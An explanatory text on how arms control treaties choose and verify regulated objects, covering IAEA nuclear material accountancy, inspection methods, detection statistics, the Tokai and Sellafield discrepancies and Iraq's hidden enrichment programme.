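# Materials, facilities and delivery systems as regulated objects in nuclear and chemical arms control

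## What a treaty regulates, and how compliance is checked

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states limit or ban the development, production, possession or use of certain weapons. A treaty may aim to stop more countries from building nuclear bombs, to prevent gas attacks, or to ensure that neither of two nuclear powers could gain by striking first. Inspectors cannot check these aims directly, because a first strike lies in the future and only a few officials may know of a decision to build a bomb. Negotiators therefore choose something physical that is closely enough connected to the feared event, such as kilograms of plutonium or missile silos, and the parties agree to report it, limit it and let others check it. The *regulated object* is the thing to which the limits and inspections apply. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence, where an agreement might count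 chips or require states to declare the large computations that produce new models.

A treaty that defines its regulated object badly can fail to prevent the harm it targets. Before the First World War, according to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the European powers banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which the rule technically allowed. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting weapons designed to blind, whatever their power or construction. It therefore covers devices that nobody had thought of when states agreed to it, and Lamberth and Scharre consider it a success so far. But inspectors cannot measure a designer's intent, and treaties that depend on inspection have mostly regulated cruder objects that are easier to see.

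### The chain from input to use

Before a weapon can be used, someone has to obtain the materials, process them with suitable equipment at some site, assemble the weapon, and mount it on something that can carry it to a target. A treaty can regulate any of these steps, or only the use of the weapon.

| Link | Example | An agreement that attaches there |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uranium, plutonium, the chemicals from which nerve agents are made | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968); Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
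| Equipment | Centrifuges that enrich uranium | Iran nuclear deal (2015) |
| Sites | Plants built to make chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Finished weapons | Shells filled with mustard gas | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Delivery systems | Missile silos, launch tubes on submarines | SALT I (1972) |
| Use | Gas attacks in war | Geneva Protocol (1925) |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, works through the early part of this chain for individual states. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) uses the term "acquisition path" for the steps by which a state could obtain enough metal for one nuclear explosive. The path does not include building the explosive. In one example, a state takes declared spent reactor fuel, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a site unknown to the inspectors.

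Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Monitoring material also provides early warning, since a state caught removing plutonium from a store still has to make it into a weapon. The drawback is that the same material fuels power stations, so inspectors spend most of their effort on lawful activity.

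Limits on delivery systems are easier to check than limits on materials, but they cover less of what a state needs to build a weapon. A missile silo, for example, has almost no civilian use and is large enough to photograph from orbit. But a limit on silos does not restrict the warheads in storage or the material from which a state could make more.

After negotiators choose which link in the chain to regulate, they must still define where it begins. The IAEA's full procedures start when uranium pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched (processed to raise its share of the fissile isotope uranium-235) leaves the plant. They do not cover uranium in mines or ore-processing plants.

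### Three families of treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970, and nearly all states belong to it. Five of them, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, may keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967. The other parties promise never to make or acquire one, and retain the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The regulated object is nuclear material, which ranges from natural uranium and thorium to enriched uranium and plutonium. Each party without nuclear weapons concludes an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on *safeguards*, the agency's term for the checks its inspectors carry out. The five nuclear-weapon states offer the agency a list of facilities it may choose to inspect.

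Nearly all states are also parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. It bans chemical weapons for all parties and requires them to destroy any they have, along with the plants that made them. The treaty regulates munitions, facilities, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. The most important of these chemicals and ingredients appear on three lists called schedules. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit ordinary chemical companies as well as military depots.

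The third family had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. It runs from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s through the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 to New START of 2010. It was meant to cap, and later cut, the long-range nuclear forces that each side aimed at the other. It first regulated the *launcher*, meaning the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a missile is fired, and the later treaties added missiles and warheads. The two countries checked each other, without an international agency. New START expired in February 2026, which left them without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), they were still not negotiating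 a successor at the end of the year, and a summit with China in November had produced only a promise of dialogue.

### Declarations, correct and complete

Most inspection systems begin with a *declaration*, a state's formal report of the regulated objects it holds, with their amounts and locations. The standard agreement for NPT parties without nuclear weapons requires a state to send its initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds an inventory from that report and updates it from later reports, which are due within 30 days of the end of any month in which the stock changed. Many states have also accepted an *additional protocol*, a supplementary agreement to report on matters other than the material itself, including fuel-cycle research, the buildings on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. A state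 with nothing to report under a heading must write "nothing to declare", so that it cannot later explain an omission as an oversight.

A declaration is *correct* if what the state declared is true, and *complete* if the state declared everything it should have. Inspectors can largely check correctness by visiting the declared place and measuring what is there. To establish completeness, they would have to show that nothing else that should have been declared exists anywhere in the country, and the IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance of this is impossible. For its first decades the agency concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. It began to focus seriously on completeness in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states that had accepted inspections of their whole nuclear programme.

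The IAEA's yearly findings distinguish between states where it can vouch for all nuclear material and those where it can vouch only for declared material. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports that among 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, the agency concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states that had no additional protocol. The stronger finding means that the agency evaluated all the information it had and found no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared, which does not prove that there was none.

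Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons stockpile, which other states then helped to destroy, but the declaration was incomplete. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general told member states that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs belonged to stocks the Assad government had never declared, so more accurate measurement of the declared stockpile would not have revealed them.

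### Satellites, routine visits and challenges

The least intrusive way for a state to check another's compliance with a treaty is by *national technical means*, its own satellites and other remote sensors. These were the only means of verification in SALT I. According to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into finding methods that needed no access to the other side's territory.

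Remote sensing still needs some cooperation from the country being observed. Article V of the 1972 agreement, printed in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, let each side use its satellites and barred the other from interfering with them. It also barred deliberate concealment that would impede verification, but neither side had to change its existing practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so work that had always been done under a roof could stay there. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stated for the record that it considered the article important for submarines at fitting-out yards and berths.

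In a *routine inspection*, inspectors regularly visit declared sites to check the state's declaration. IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, then verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material. On these visits they have access only to the records and to points in the facility that the agency and the state have agreed on beforehand. The state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week otherwise, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspections are well suited to testing whether a declaration is correct, but they give inspectors little chance of finding an undeclared plant elsewhere.

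A *challenge inspection* is meant for that second plant. Under the CWC, any party may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not, to settle a suspicion of cheating. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request. The nearest equivalent under the NPT is the IAEA's *special inspection*, which the agency itself requests when it finds the state's information inadequate. The agency must first consult the state, and it gets the additional access by agreement with the state. Both kinds of inspection require a reason to look at a particular place, and that reason often comes from national intelligence. Baker notes that intelligence agencies voluntarily give the IAEA tips about suspect sites.

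### What an inspection gives away

States that mean to comply may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted by Lamberth and Scharre, argue that one side needs transparency to be sure that the other is keeping to the limits, but that the same transparency "might also reveal vulnerabilities" for use in an arms race or a war. How sharp this trade-off is depends partly on two properties of the technology, both of which scholars have tested against the record of past negotiations.

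*Distinguishability* is how easily military uses of a technology can be told from civilian ones. It is low for uranium enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and the two activities may look alike from outside the building. When distinguishability is low, photographs are little help in checking compliance, and inspectors need to go inside.

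*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection may reveal. Satellites are highly integrated because armies and companies both depend on them for navigation, communication and images of the ground. An inspector who examined a satellite closely enough to rule out a hidden weapon would also learn a good deal about these uses. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals very little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so a government can more easily accept the close inspection that low distinguishability makes necessary.

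Negotiators can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy but not remove it. At a state's request, the IAEA may draw a special accounting boundary around a process step that involves commercial secrets, and measure what crosses the boundary instead of studying the step itself. Additional protocols also provide for *managed access*, in which the state and the agency agree on how to protect sensitive information during a visit. Inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. The two sides have to work out at the site which restrictions protect information and which obstruct the inspection.

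### Counting items and measuring bulk material

An inspector's work at a site depends on the physical form of the regulated object. Some objects are separate items, such as missile launchers, artillery shells and fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor). Others come in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. The IAEA classifies nuclear facilities in the same way. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, because everything in them stays in the units in which it arrived. Enrichment plants are bulk handling facilities, as are reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. A factory that turns uranium powder into fuel assemblies handles both items and bulk material, so the IAEA may split it into separate accounting areas.

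Inspectors check items by counting them, reading their serial numbers and confirming that nobody has opened or altered them. This costs little and gives an exact count, but an operator could replace a real fuel assembly with a dummy, so inspectors also take measurements that detect nuclear material without opening the item. A state could also truck assemblies from one reactor to another between visits so that they are counted twice. To counter this, the IAEA inspects both facilities at the same time, or nearly the same time.

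Bulk material has no serial numbers, so inspectors have to measure what flows in, what flows out and what remains, and each measurement carries some error. Some of the material is also out of reach because it clings to the inside of pipes, filters and machines. Operators estimate this *hold-up* from models of their equipment, which is less certain than ordinary measurement, and may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant.

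If a reactor's records list 157 fuel assemblies and inspectors count 156, one is missing, and the operator has to explain where it went. A discrepancy is harder to interpret at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium is measured rather than counted. If the plant's books show 2,000 kilograms of plutonium and the measurements total 1,996, the four-kilogram difference may be material left in the pipes, measurement error, or plutonium that someone has removed from the plant. Inspectors cannot determine which from the difference alone.

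## Accounting for nuclear material under IAEA safeguards

The NPT forbids most states to make nuclear bombs, but the inspectors who check compliance spend almost no time on bomb designs. Engineers can copy a design, memorise it or work it out again from published physics without leaving anything for an inspector to measure. Nuclear material is much easier to follow and, as Baker argues, harder to get. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and reprocess the spent fuel. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, too little for a bomb without enrichment. All bomb material therefore has to pass through a few types of plant, where inspectors can use scales, chemical analysis and radiation detectors to establish how much is present.

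The inspectors' main method is *material accountancy*, which compares inflow and outflow with the remaining stock. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) likens it to financial accounting and stock control, but notes that the differences are vast. Unlike the cash in a bank, the plutonium in a large chemical plant cannot be measured to the last gram.

### From supplied reactors to all of a state's material

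IAEA inspections once mostly followed supply rather than starting with nuclear material. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1965 system, which worked this way. If one state sold another a reactor and both asked for safeguards, inspectors could examine the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produced. They could not examine a second reactor that the buyer built next door with its own uranium and engineers unless the buyer volunteered it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and still have agreements of this older type.

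NPT parties without nuclear weapons sign a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*. The IAEA published the model text in 1972 as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153), and individual agreements follow it closely. The state accepts safeguards on all uranium, plutonium and thorium "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control, whatever the material's origin. The objective is timely detection if "significant quantities" are diverted to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of that phrase, the agency does not have to show that a state is building a bomb. If it cannot verify that the material is still in peaceful use, its Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises its work, may report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

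Safeguards rules allow a state to keep some material outside the accounts. A state may withdraw uranium from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. It must tell the agency how much it has withdrawn and agree with it on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, but it need not disclose classified information about the military activity. Australia and Brazil, which both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating the first arrangements of this kind. A state can also ask for an exemption for small amounts, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Safeguards end once the state has consumed the material or diluted it beyond recovery. The accounts also cannot reveal material that a state never entered in them, a problem the additional protocol addresses.

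States with little or no nuclear material can add a *small quantities protocol* to their safeguards agreement, which suspends most of the agreement's procedures. The original wording suspended even the initial report and the agency's right to verify. According to the IAEA, this wording significantly affects its ability to draw a sound yearly conclusion about the states that still use it.

### Dividing a plant into accounts

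Each state accounts for its own nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies its accounts. INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run a national system of accounting and control, with procedures for measuring material, estimating measurement errors, taking inventory and evaluating unmeasured losses. The agency must make full use of this system and avoid duplicating its work. It must also make its own measurements, and it takes into account how independent the national system is of plant operators.

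Before nuclear material enters a new plant, the state gives the agency *design information*: the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route that material takes through it, and the operator's plans for measuring it. If the state considers a drawing especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. They may also visit the plant to compare it with the drawings. At a reprocessing plant, they do much of this checking during construction, because an undeclared pipe could let plutonium solution bypass the measuring tank, and nobody can inspect the pipes once they are highly radioactive and behind thick concrete.

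The agency uses the design to divide the plant into *material balance areas*. For each area, it must be possible to determine the amount of material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. A reprocessing plant typically has one area for the spent fuel pool, one for the chemical process and one for the store of finished plutonium. *Key measurement points* lie within and between these areas, at places where the material is in a form that instruments can measure. For example, dissolved fuel collects in a tank at the entrance to the chemical process. The operator determines the volume or weight of the liquid and multiplies it by the plutonium concentration found in a sample to calculate the amount of plutonium.

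Smaller material balance areas make a loss easier to locate, but each extra boundary needs another set of measurements. Well-chosen boundaries can reduce this work. If a thick wall surrounds an area and cameras cover its only two doors, inspectors can concentrate on what passes through the doors.

### The yearly balance

Between stocktakings, the operator records each change in the stock and the state reports it to the IAEA in an *inventory change report*. Imports, deliveries from other areas and plutonium produced in reactor fuel increase the stock. Exports, shipments, measured waste and accidental losses reduce it, as does *nuclear loss*, the transformation of material into other elements or isotopes through nuclear reactions. The reports give plutonium in grams for each batch, and the operator must keep the underlying records for at least five years.

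About once a year the operator stops or slows the plant and takes a *physical inventory*, listing and measuring everything that is there. Within 30 days the state sends the agency a material balance report, which sets the measured stock against the stock in the books. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Receipts here include all increases, and shipments include all decreases, such as waste and nuclear loss. Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. Its books then show 400 kilograms. If the operator measures 395, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kilograms. If the operator measures 406 instead, the MUF is minus 6. The plant has not created plutonium, so a negative MUF must come from measurement error or a bookkeeping mistake. The same causes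 can produce a positive MUF.

A second kind of discrepancy arises when one plant ships material to another. The sender measures or calculates the contents of a batch, the receiver measures them, and the two figures rarely match exactly. The agreement has a separate entry for this *shipper/receiver difference* so that it is not counted in the receiving plant's MUF.

Under INFCIRC/153, the technical result of the IAEA's work is a statement, for each material balance area, of the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a specific period and the limits of accuracy of that figure. For example, a statement that 5 kilograms are unaccounted for, plus or minus 160 kilograms, is a complete result. The judgement about whether the state has diverted any material comes later and also draws on other evidence.

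### How inspectors test the operator's figures

The operator supplies every number in the MUF formula, so a dishonest one could hide a theft by overstating the closing stock. Inspectors therefore select items and batches at random and measure them independently. They may watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates for the agency's own analysis, and check the calibration of the plant's instruments. If the operator's values for the selected items are on average higher than the inspectors', the inspectors scale up the difference to the whole stock and correct the MUF accordingly. An operator who hides the theft of 10 kilograms of plutonium by adding 10 kilograms to the recorded closing stock can report a MUF of zero, but the comparison should show a difference of about 10 kilograms, subject to the inspectors' measurement errors.

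Measuring everything again at every visit would take too long, so inspectors use seals and cameras to show that earlier measurements still hold. The classic IAEA seal is a small metal cap closed over the ends of a wire. Each has its own number and a pattern of marks inside, which the agency photographs before use and checks when the seal is returned. Anyone who opens the sealed container has to break the wire or the cap. Cameras cover places that cannot be sealed, such as a fuel pool in daily use. Seals, cameras and inspectors' visits together provide *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that an object has not been moved or altered. If a camera fails or somebody breaks a seal, the record has a gap, and inspectors may have to measure the material again.

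INFCIRC/153 also limits how much inspection a state has to accept each year. The maximum for each reactor or sealed store is a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 inspector-days. For a plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is greater. E is the greater of the plant's stock and yearly throughput, measured in *effective kilograms*, which give more weight to material closer to use in a weapon. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 4% is 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 90% is 810. A plant with a yearly throughput of 8,000 kilograms of plutonium may receive up to 30 × √8,000, or about 2,680 inspector-days, more than fifty times the maximum for a reactor.

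### Significant quantities and detection times

The model agreement gives no numbers for "significant quantities" or "timely detection", but the IAEA later set them. A *significant quantity* (SQ) is the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The detection time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates this conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for the same elements in spent fuel, and three months to a year for low-enriched uranium, which still needs enriching.

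| Material | One significant quantity | Goal for detecting its diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if in spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if fresh, three months if in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | One year |
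| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

The IAEA does not count plutonium containing more than 80% plutonium-238, because such plutonium gives off too much heat for a practical weapon. The agency also accepts a longer interval for spent fuel in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

These goals determine how often the agency inspects. Military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 interrupted the agency's work there. At the end of July, it reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium was one month. The IAEA (2026) noted that verification of the declared stock was therefore already overdue.

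### Countable items

A common type of power reactor holds 157 fuel assemblies. Each contains roughly 460 kilograms of uranium when new, including some 18 kilograms of uranium-235 if the enrichment is 4%. About four fresh assemblies therefore make one SQ of low-enriched uranium. After a few years in the core, an assembly contains 4 or 5 kilograms of plutonium, so two of them make one SQ of plutonium. Since inspectors count the assemblies, the MUF of such a reactor should be exactly zero.

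Inspectors usually verify the core during refuelling, when the reactor lid is off and an underwater camera can show the assemblies and their numbers. In the storage pool, they look for the faint blue Cherenkov light that radioactive fuel produces in water but a dummy assembly would not. They rely on seals and cameras until the next visit. Reactors that refuel while running need more equipment. The Canadian CANDU design uses thousands of small fuel bundles, each containing well under 100 grams of plutonium when it leaves the core, and automatic counters register every bundle as it comes out.

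Spent fuel assemblies can be counted exactly, but the amount of plutonium in them is uncertain. The operator calculates it from the reactor's power history and records the result in the accounts. Nobody measures the plutonium directly until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel. If the fuel goes to permanent storage instead, nobody may ever measure its plutonium accurately, and the IAEA relies on each assembly staying intact and in its place.

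Random sampling works very well for items. Suppose a store holds 300 sealed cans, each containing one kilogram of plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kilograms could empty eight cans and replace the contents with something of the same weight. If inspectors measure 94 cans at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the eight. The state could instead remove a tenth of the plutonium from each of 80 cans. A random sample would then almost certainly include some of them, but the inspectors would need instruments precise enough to detect a 10% shortfall. Inspectors therefore check many items quickly with portable detectors and send a few samples to a laboratory.

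### A reprocessing plant that handles eight tonnes a year

Japan has been building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho since 1993. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA expects a plant of this kind to close its material balance with an uncertainty of about 1% of throughput, or 80 kilograms. Errors of 0.7% in measuring both the plutonium entering the plant and the plutonium leaving it would produce this uncertainty. Each error amounts to 56 kilograms, and if they are independent, they combine to √(56² + 56²), or about 79 kilograms.

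The 80 kilograms are a standard deviation. If nobody took any material and the year could be repeated many times, the material unaccounted for (MUF) would follow a bell curve around zero, with about two-thirds of the results between minus 80 and plus 80 kilograms. If inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms, an honest operator has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. A lower threshold would detect smaller thefts but cause more false alarms. Even at 5%, a country with twenty such balances a year would face one false alarm a year on average.

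A real loss shifts the whole bell curve upwards. For the MUF to exceed the threshold with a probability of 95%, the centre of the curve has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above it. The smallest loss that the inspectors can reliably detect is therefore

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg,

which is about 33 significant quantities. The loss of a single SQ would hardly register. It would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. To detect 8 kilograms with the same reliability, the operator would have to close the balance with an uncertainty of 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of throughput, which is some thirty times better than the agency expects. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a calculation of this kind in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990) and doubted that accountancy could meet the agency's goal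 at large plants.

The calculation describes the power of one test, based on a single yearly balance. The agency uses other measures alongside that test, so the calculation does not mean that a state could remove 263 kilograms undetected.

### Shorter balances, process monitoring and surveillance

One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. If the plant does this every month, about 667 kilograms pass through between balances, and 1% of that is 6.7 kilograms. The reliably detectable loss falls to 22 kilograms, a little under three SQ, and it can be detected within weeks instead of a year. But the operator cannot empty the plant every month, so it has to estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the process is running, which adds a new source of error to each balance.

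Monthly balances are also less effective against a slow theft. If the errors are independent from month to month, they partly cancel. The standard deviation over a year is then 6.7 × √12, or 23 kilograms, and inspectors can reliably detect a total loss of about 76 kilograms. But a badly calibrated tank produces the same error every month. If all the errors were like this, they would add up to 80 kilograms over the year, and the detectable loss would again be 263 kilograms. Real plants have both kinds of error, so better calibration can improve detection more than more frequent balances.

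*Process monitoring* tracks how the plant operates as well as its material totals. Sensors record the level, density and temperature in the tanks every few minutes. When solution leaves one tank, the same volume should appear in the next. A drop without a matching rise needs an explanation, even if it is far too small to affect the yearly MUF. Many of the sensors also serve the operator, so inspectors have to be sure that nobody has altered the signal. An unexplained drop may also be due to evaporation or a faulty gauge. The data help inspectors decide where to look, but they measure missing material less accurately than accountancy does.

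INFCIRC/153 describes containment and surveillance as complementary to accountancy. In a large reprocessing plant they may well be the stronger safeguard. The plutonium is behind concrete, only a few openings are large enough to remove it through, and cameras and radiation detectors can cover them. Anyone diverting material would have to evade these devices as well as the material balance. But surveillance depends on continuity. After a long camera failure at an item store, inspectors can recount the items and restore the record. In the process area they would have to rely on measuring the material, and the cameras were installed to compensate for the uncertainty in that measurement.

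The agency planned all of these measures for Rokkasho, including monthly interim balances, its own monitoring of solutions, and an on-site laboratory so that samples need not travel to Austria. Including such equipment in a plant's original design spares operators a refit, which would cost much more. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes the agency's efforts to persuade designers of new reactors and plants to consider inspection from the start.

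### Discrepancies at Tokai and Sellafield

A discrepancy can grow large without any evidence of theft, as it did at one of Japan's older plants at Tokai, which began making fuel from plutonium oxide in 1988. Fine powder built up year by year inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which operators handle plutonium. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, drew public attention to about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine SQ, that the operator could not measure properly. The operator and the IAEA maintained that the powder was still in the equipment. To show this, the operator had to take equipment apart, clean it and recover the material, at a reported cost of about $100 million. By late 1996 the unmeasured amount was below 10 kilograms, which could still have exceeded one SQ.

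The Tokai reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan's science ministry disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have since 1977. The shortfall was about 3% of the 6,890 kilograms in question, or nearly 26 significant quantities. Three months later the ministry reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. It attributed the rest to plutonium in the liquid waste, plutonium left on pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and the radioactive decay of plutonium-241 into americium. INFCIRC/153 has entries for discarded waste and for nuclear loss, so better bookkeeping at the time could have prevented much of the alarm. The remaining 59 kilograms were less than 1% of 25 years' production, a respectable result for a chemical plant of that age, but still more than seven significant quantities.

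At Sellafield in England, nuclear material was actually lost from the process. British newspapers reported in February 2005 that the site's accounts for the previous year showed 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator called this a normal accounting figure and denied that any material was missing. Two months later, a remote camera at the site's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) found about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel on the floor of a sealed cell. The liquid contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium (20 SQ). It had leaked from a broken pipe at one of the tanks used to measure incoming material. The tanks hung freely for weighing, and their movement had gradually fatigued the metal. The leak had probably begun by the summer of 2004, and the pipe had broken completely in January 2005.

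The leak at THORP involved no diversion. The steel-lined cell held the liquid, preventing any harm, and the operator later pumped it back into the process. The case is still discouraging as a test of detection, because staff took about eight months to notice that twenty significant quantities had left the pipework. The IAEA's goal is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Level readings and samples from the cell had shown signs of a leak, but the operators explained them away. An accounting discrepancy in the spring finally prompted the camera inspection. The loss occurred around the first accurate measuring point, where the only earlier figures for comparison were the reactor operators' calculations of what their spent fuel contained.

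### The dispute over eight kilograms

All these comparisons depend on the size of the significant quantity, and critics have long argued that the IAEA sets it too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has since stated that 4 kilograms are hypothetically enough for one explosive device. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995) for cutting the agency's figures to about an eighth. They estimated that a skilled designer could get an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT from about one kilogram of plutonium.

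The IAEA replies that the SQ includes the material a state would unavoidably lose in converting plutonium to metal and machining it, and was never meant to be the smallest amount that can explode. The values date from a 1967 United Nations expert report and assume that a state without test experience is building a first, fairly simple weapon. Cochran and Paine's lowest figures assume a much more sophisticated design. The IAEA's defence is reasonable for a newcomer working alone, but weaker for one that has received a tested design from abroad. A state could also recycle much of the scrap from machining, so it would need less than 8 kilograms per weapon if it made several.

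Lowering the significant quantity would require inspectors to measure many more items where material is stored as separate items. In the store of 300 one-kilogram cans, they have to measure 94 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of eight empty cans. If a single can were a significant quantity, they would have to measure 285 for the same chance. At a large reprocessing plant the change would make little practical difference, because the instruments already determine what inspectors can detect. The 263 kilograms would count as 263 significant quantities instead of 33.

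A similar objection applies to the detection times. If a state can turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, a monthly inspection may discover the diversion only after the parts exist. Frequent visits reduce this risk, and continuous monitoring reduces it further, but the detection goal for metal is still longer than the conversion time. The margin is better for most civilian plutonium, which is in oxide or spent fuel and takes longer to convert.

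### The present scale of inspection

The IAEA reported carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025 as nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The agency also acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. The ratio of about eight verified seals to each visit suggests how much the system depends on preserving earlier measurements between visits.

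The workload is growing because the amount of material under safeguards increases every year and more countries want nuclear power. Madden reports that Massimo Aparo, the head of the agency's safeguards department, considers its operating environment more technologically demanding and more financially strained than ever. Some new reactor designs add to the strain because their fuel is a liquid or thousands of small pebbles. Reactors have until now been the easiest facilities to check, but inspectors will have to treat these ones more like bulk-handling plants.

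## Iraq and Iran: nuclear material the inspectors could not see

In the 1980s Iraq's accounts for its declared nuclear material balanced every year, but Iraq also held uranium that it did not declare. Inspectors knew the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock to within a few kilograms until June 2025 and have not seen the material since.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Its most sensitive declared material was research-reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. After Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor there in 1981, Iraq began to develop uranium enrichment in secret. It relied mainly on a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. Machines called calutrons send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where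 the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. The process is slow and uses a great deal of electricity, but most of the technical details had been public for decades.

Iraqi engineers developed the calutrons at Tuwaitha, where for years inspectors had the right to enter only the few buildings that held declared material. Iraq built its production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to make about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Some of the uranium came from Iraqi phosphate ore. This supply did not appear in the accounts because full accounting begins at a later stage than ore concentrate. Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by not reporting that it had purified the uranium, but the omission left no discrepancy in the figures for the reactor fuel. Iraq also irradiated undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium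 from it.

Iraq's declared fuel was itself a risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel and make one bomb within months. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel that November and found all of it in place, but Iraq planned to remove it between inspections. Only the bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the work.

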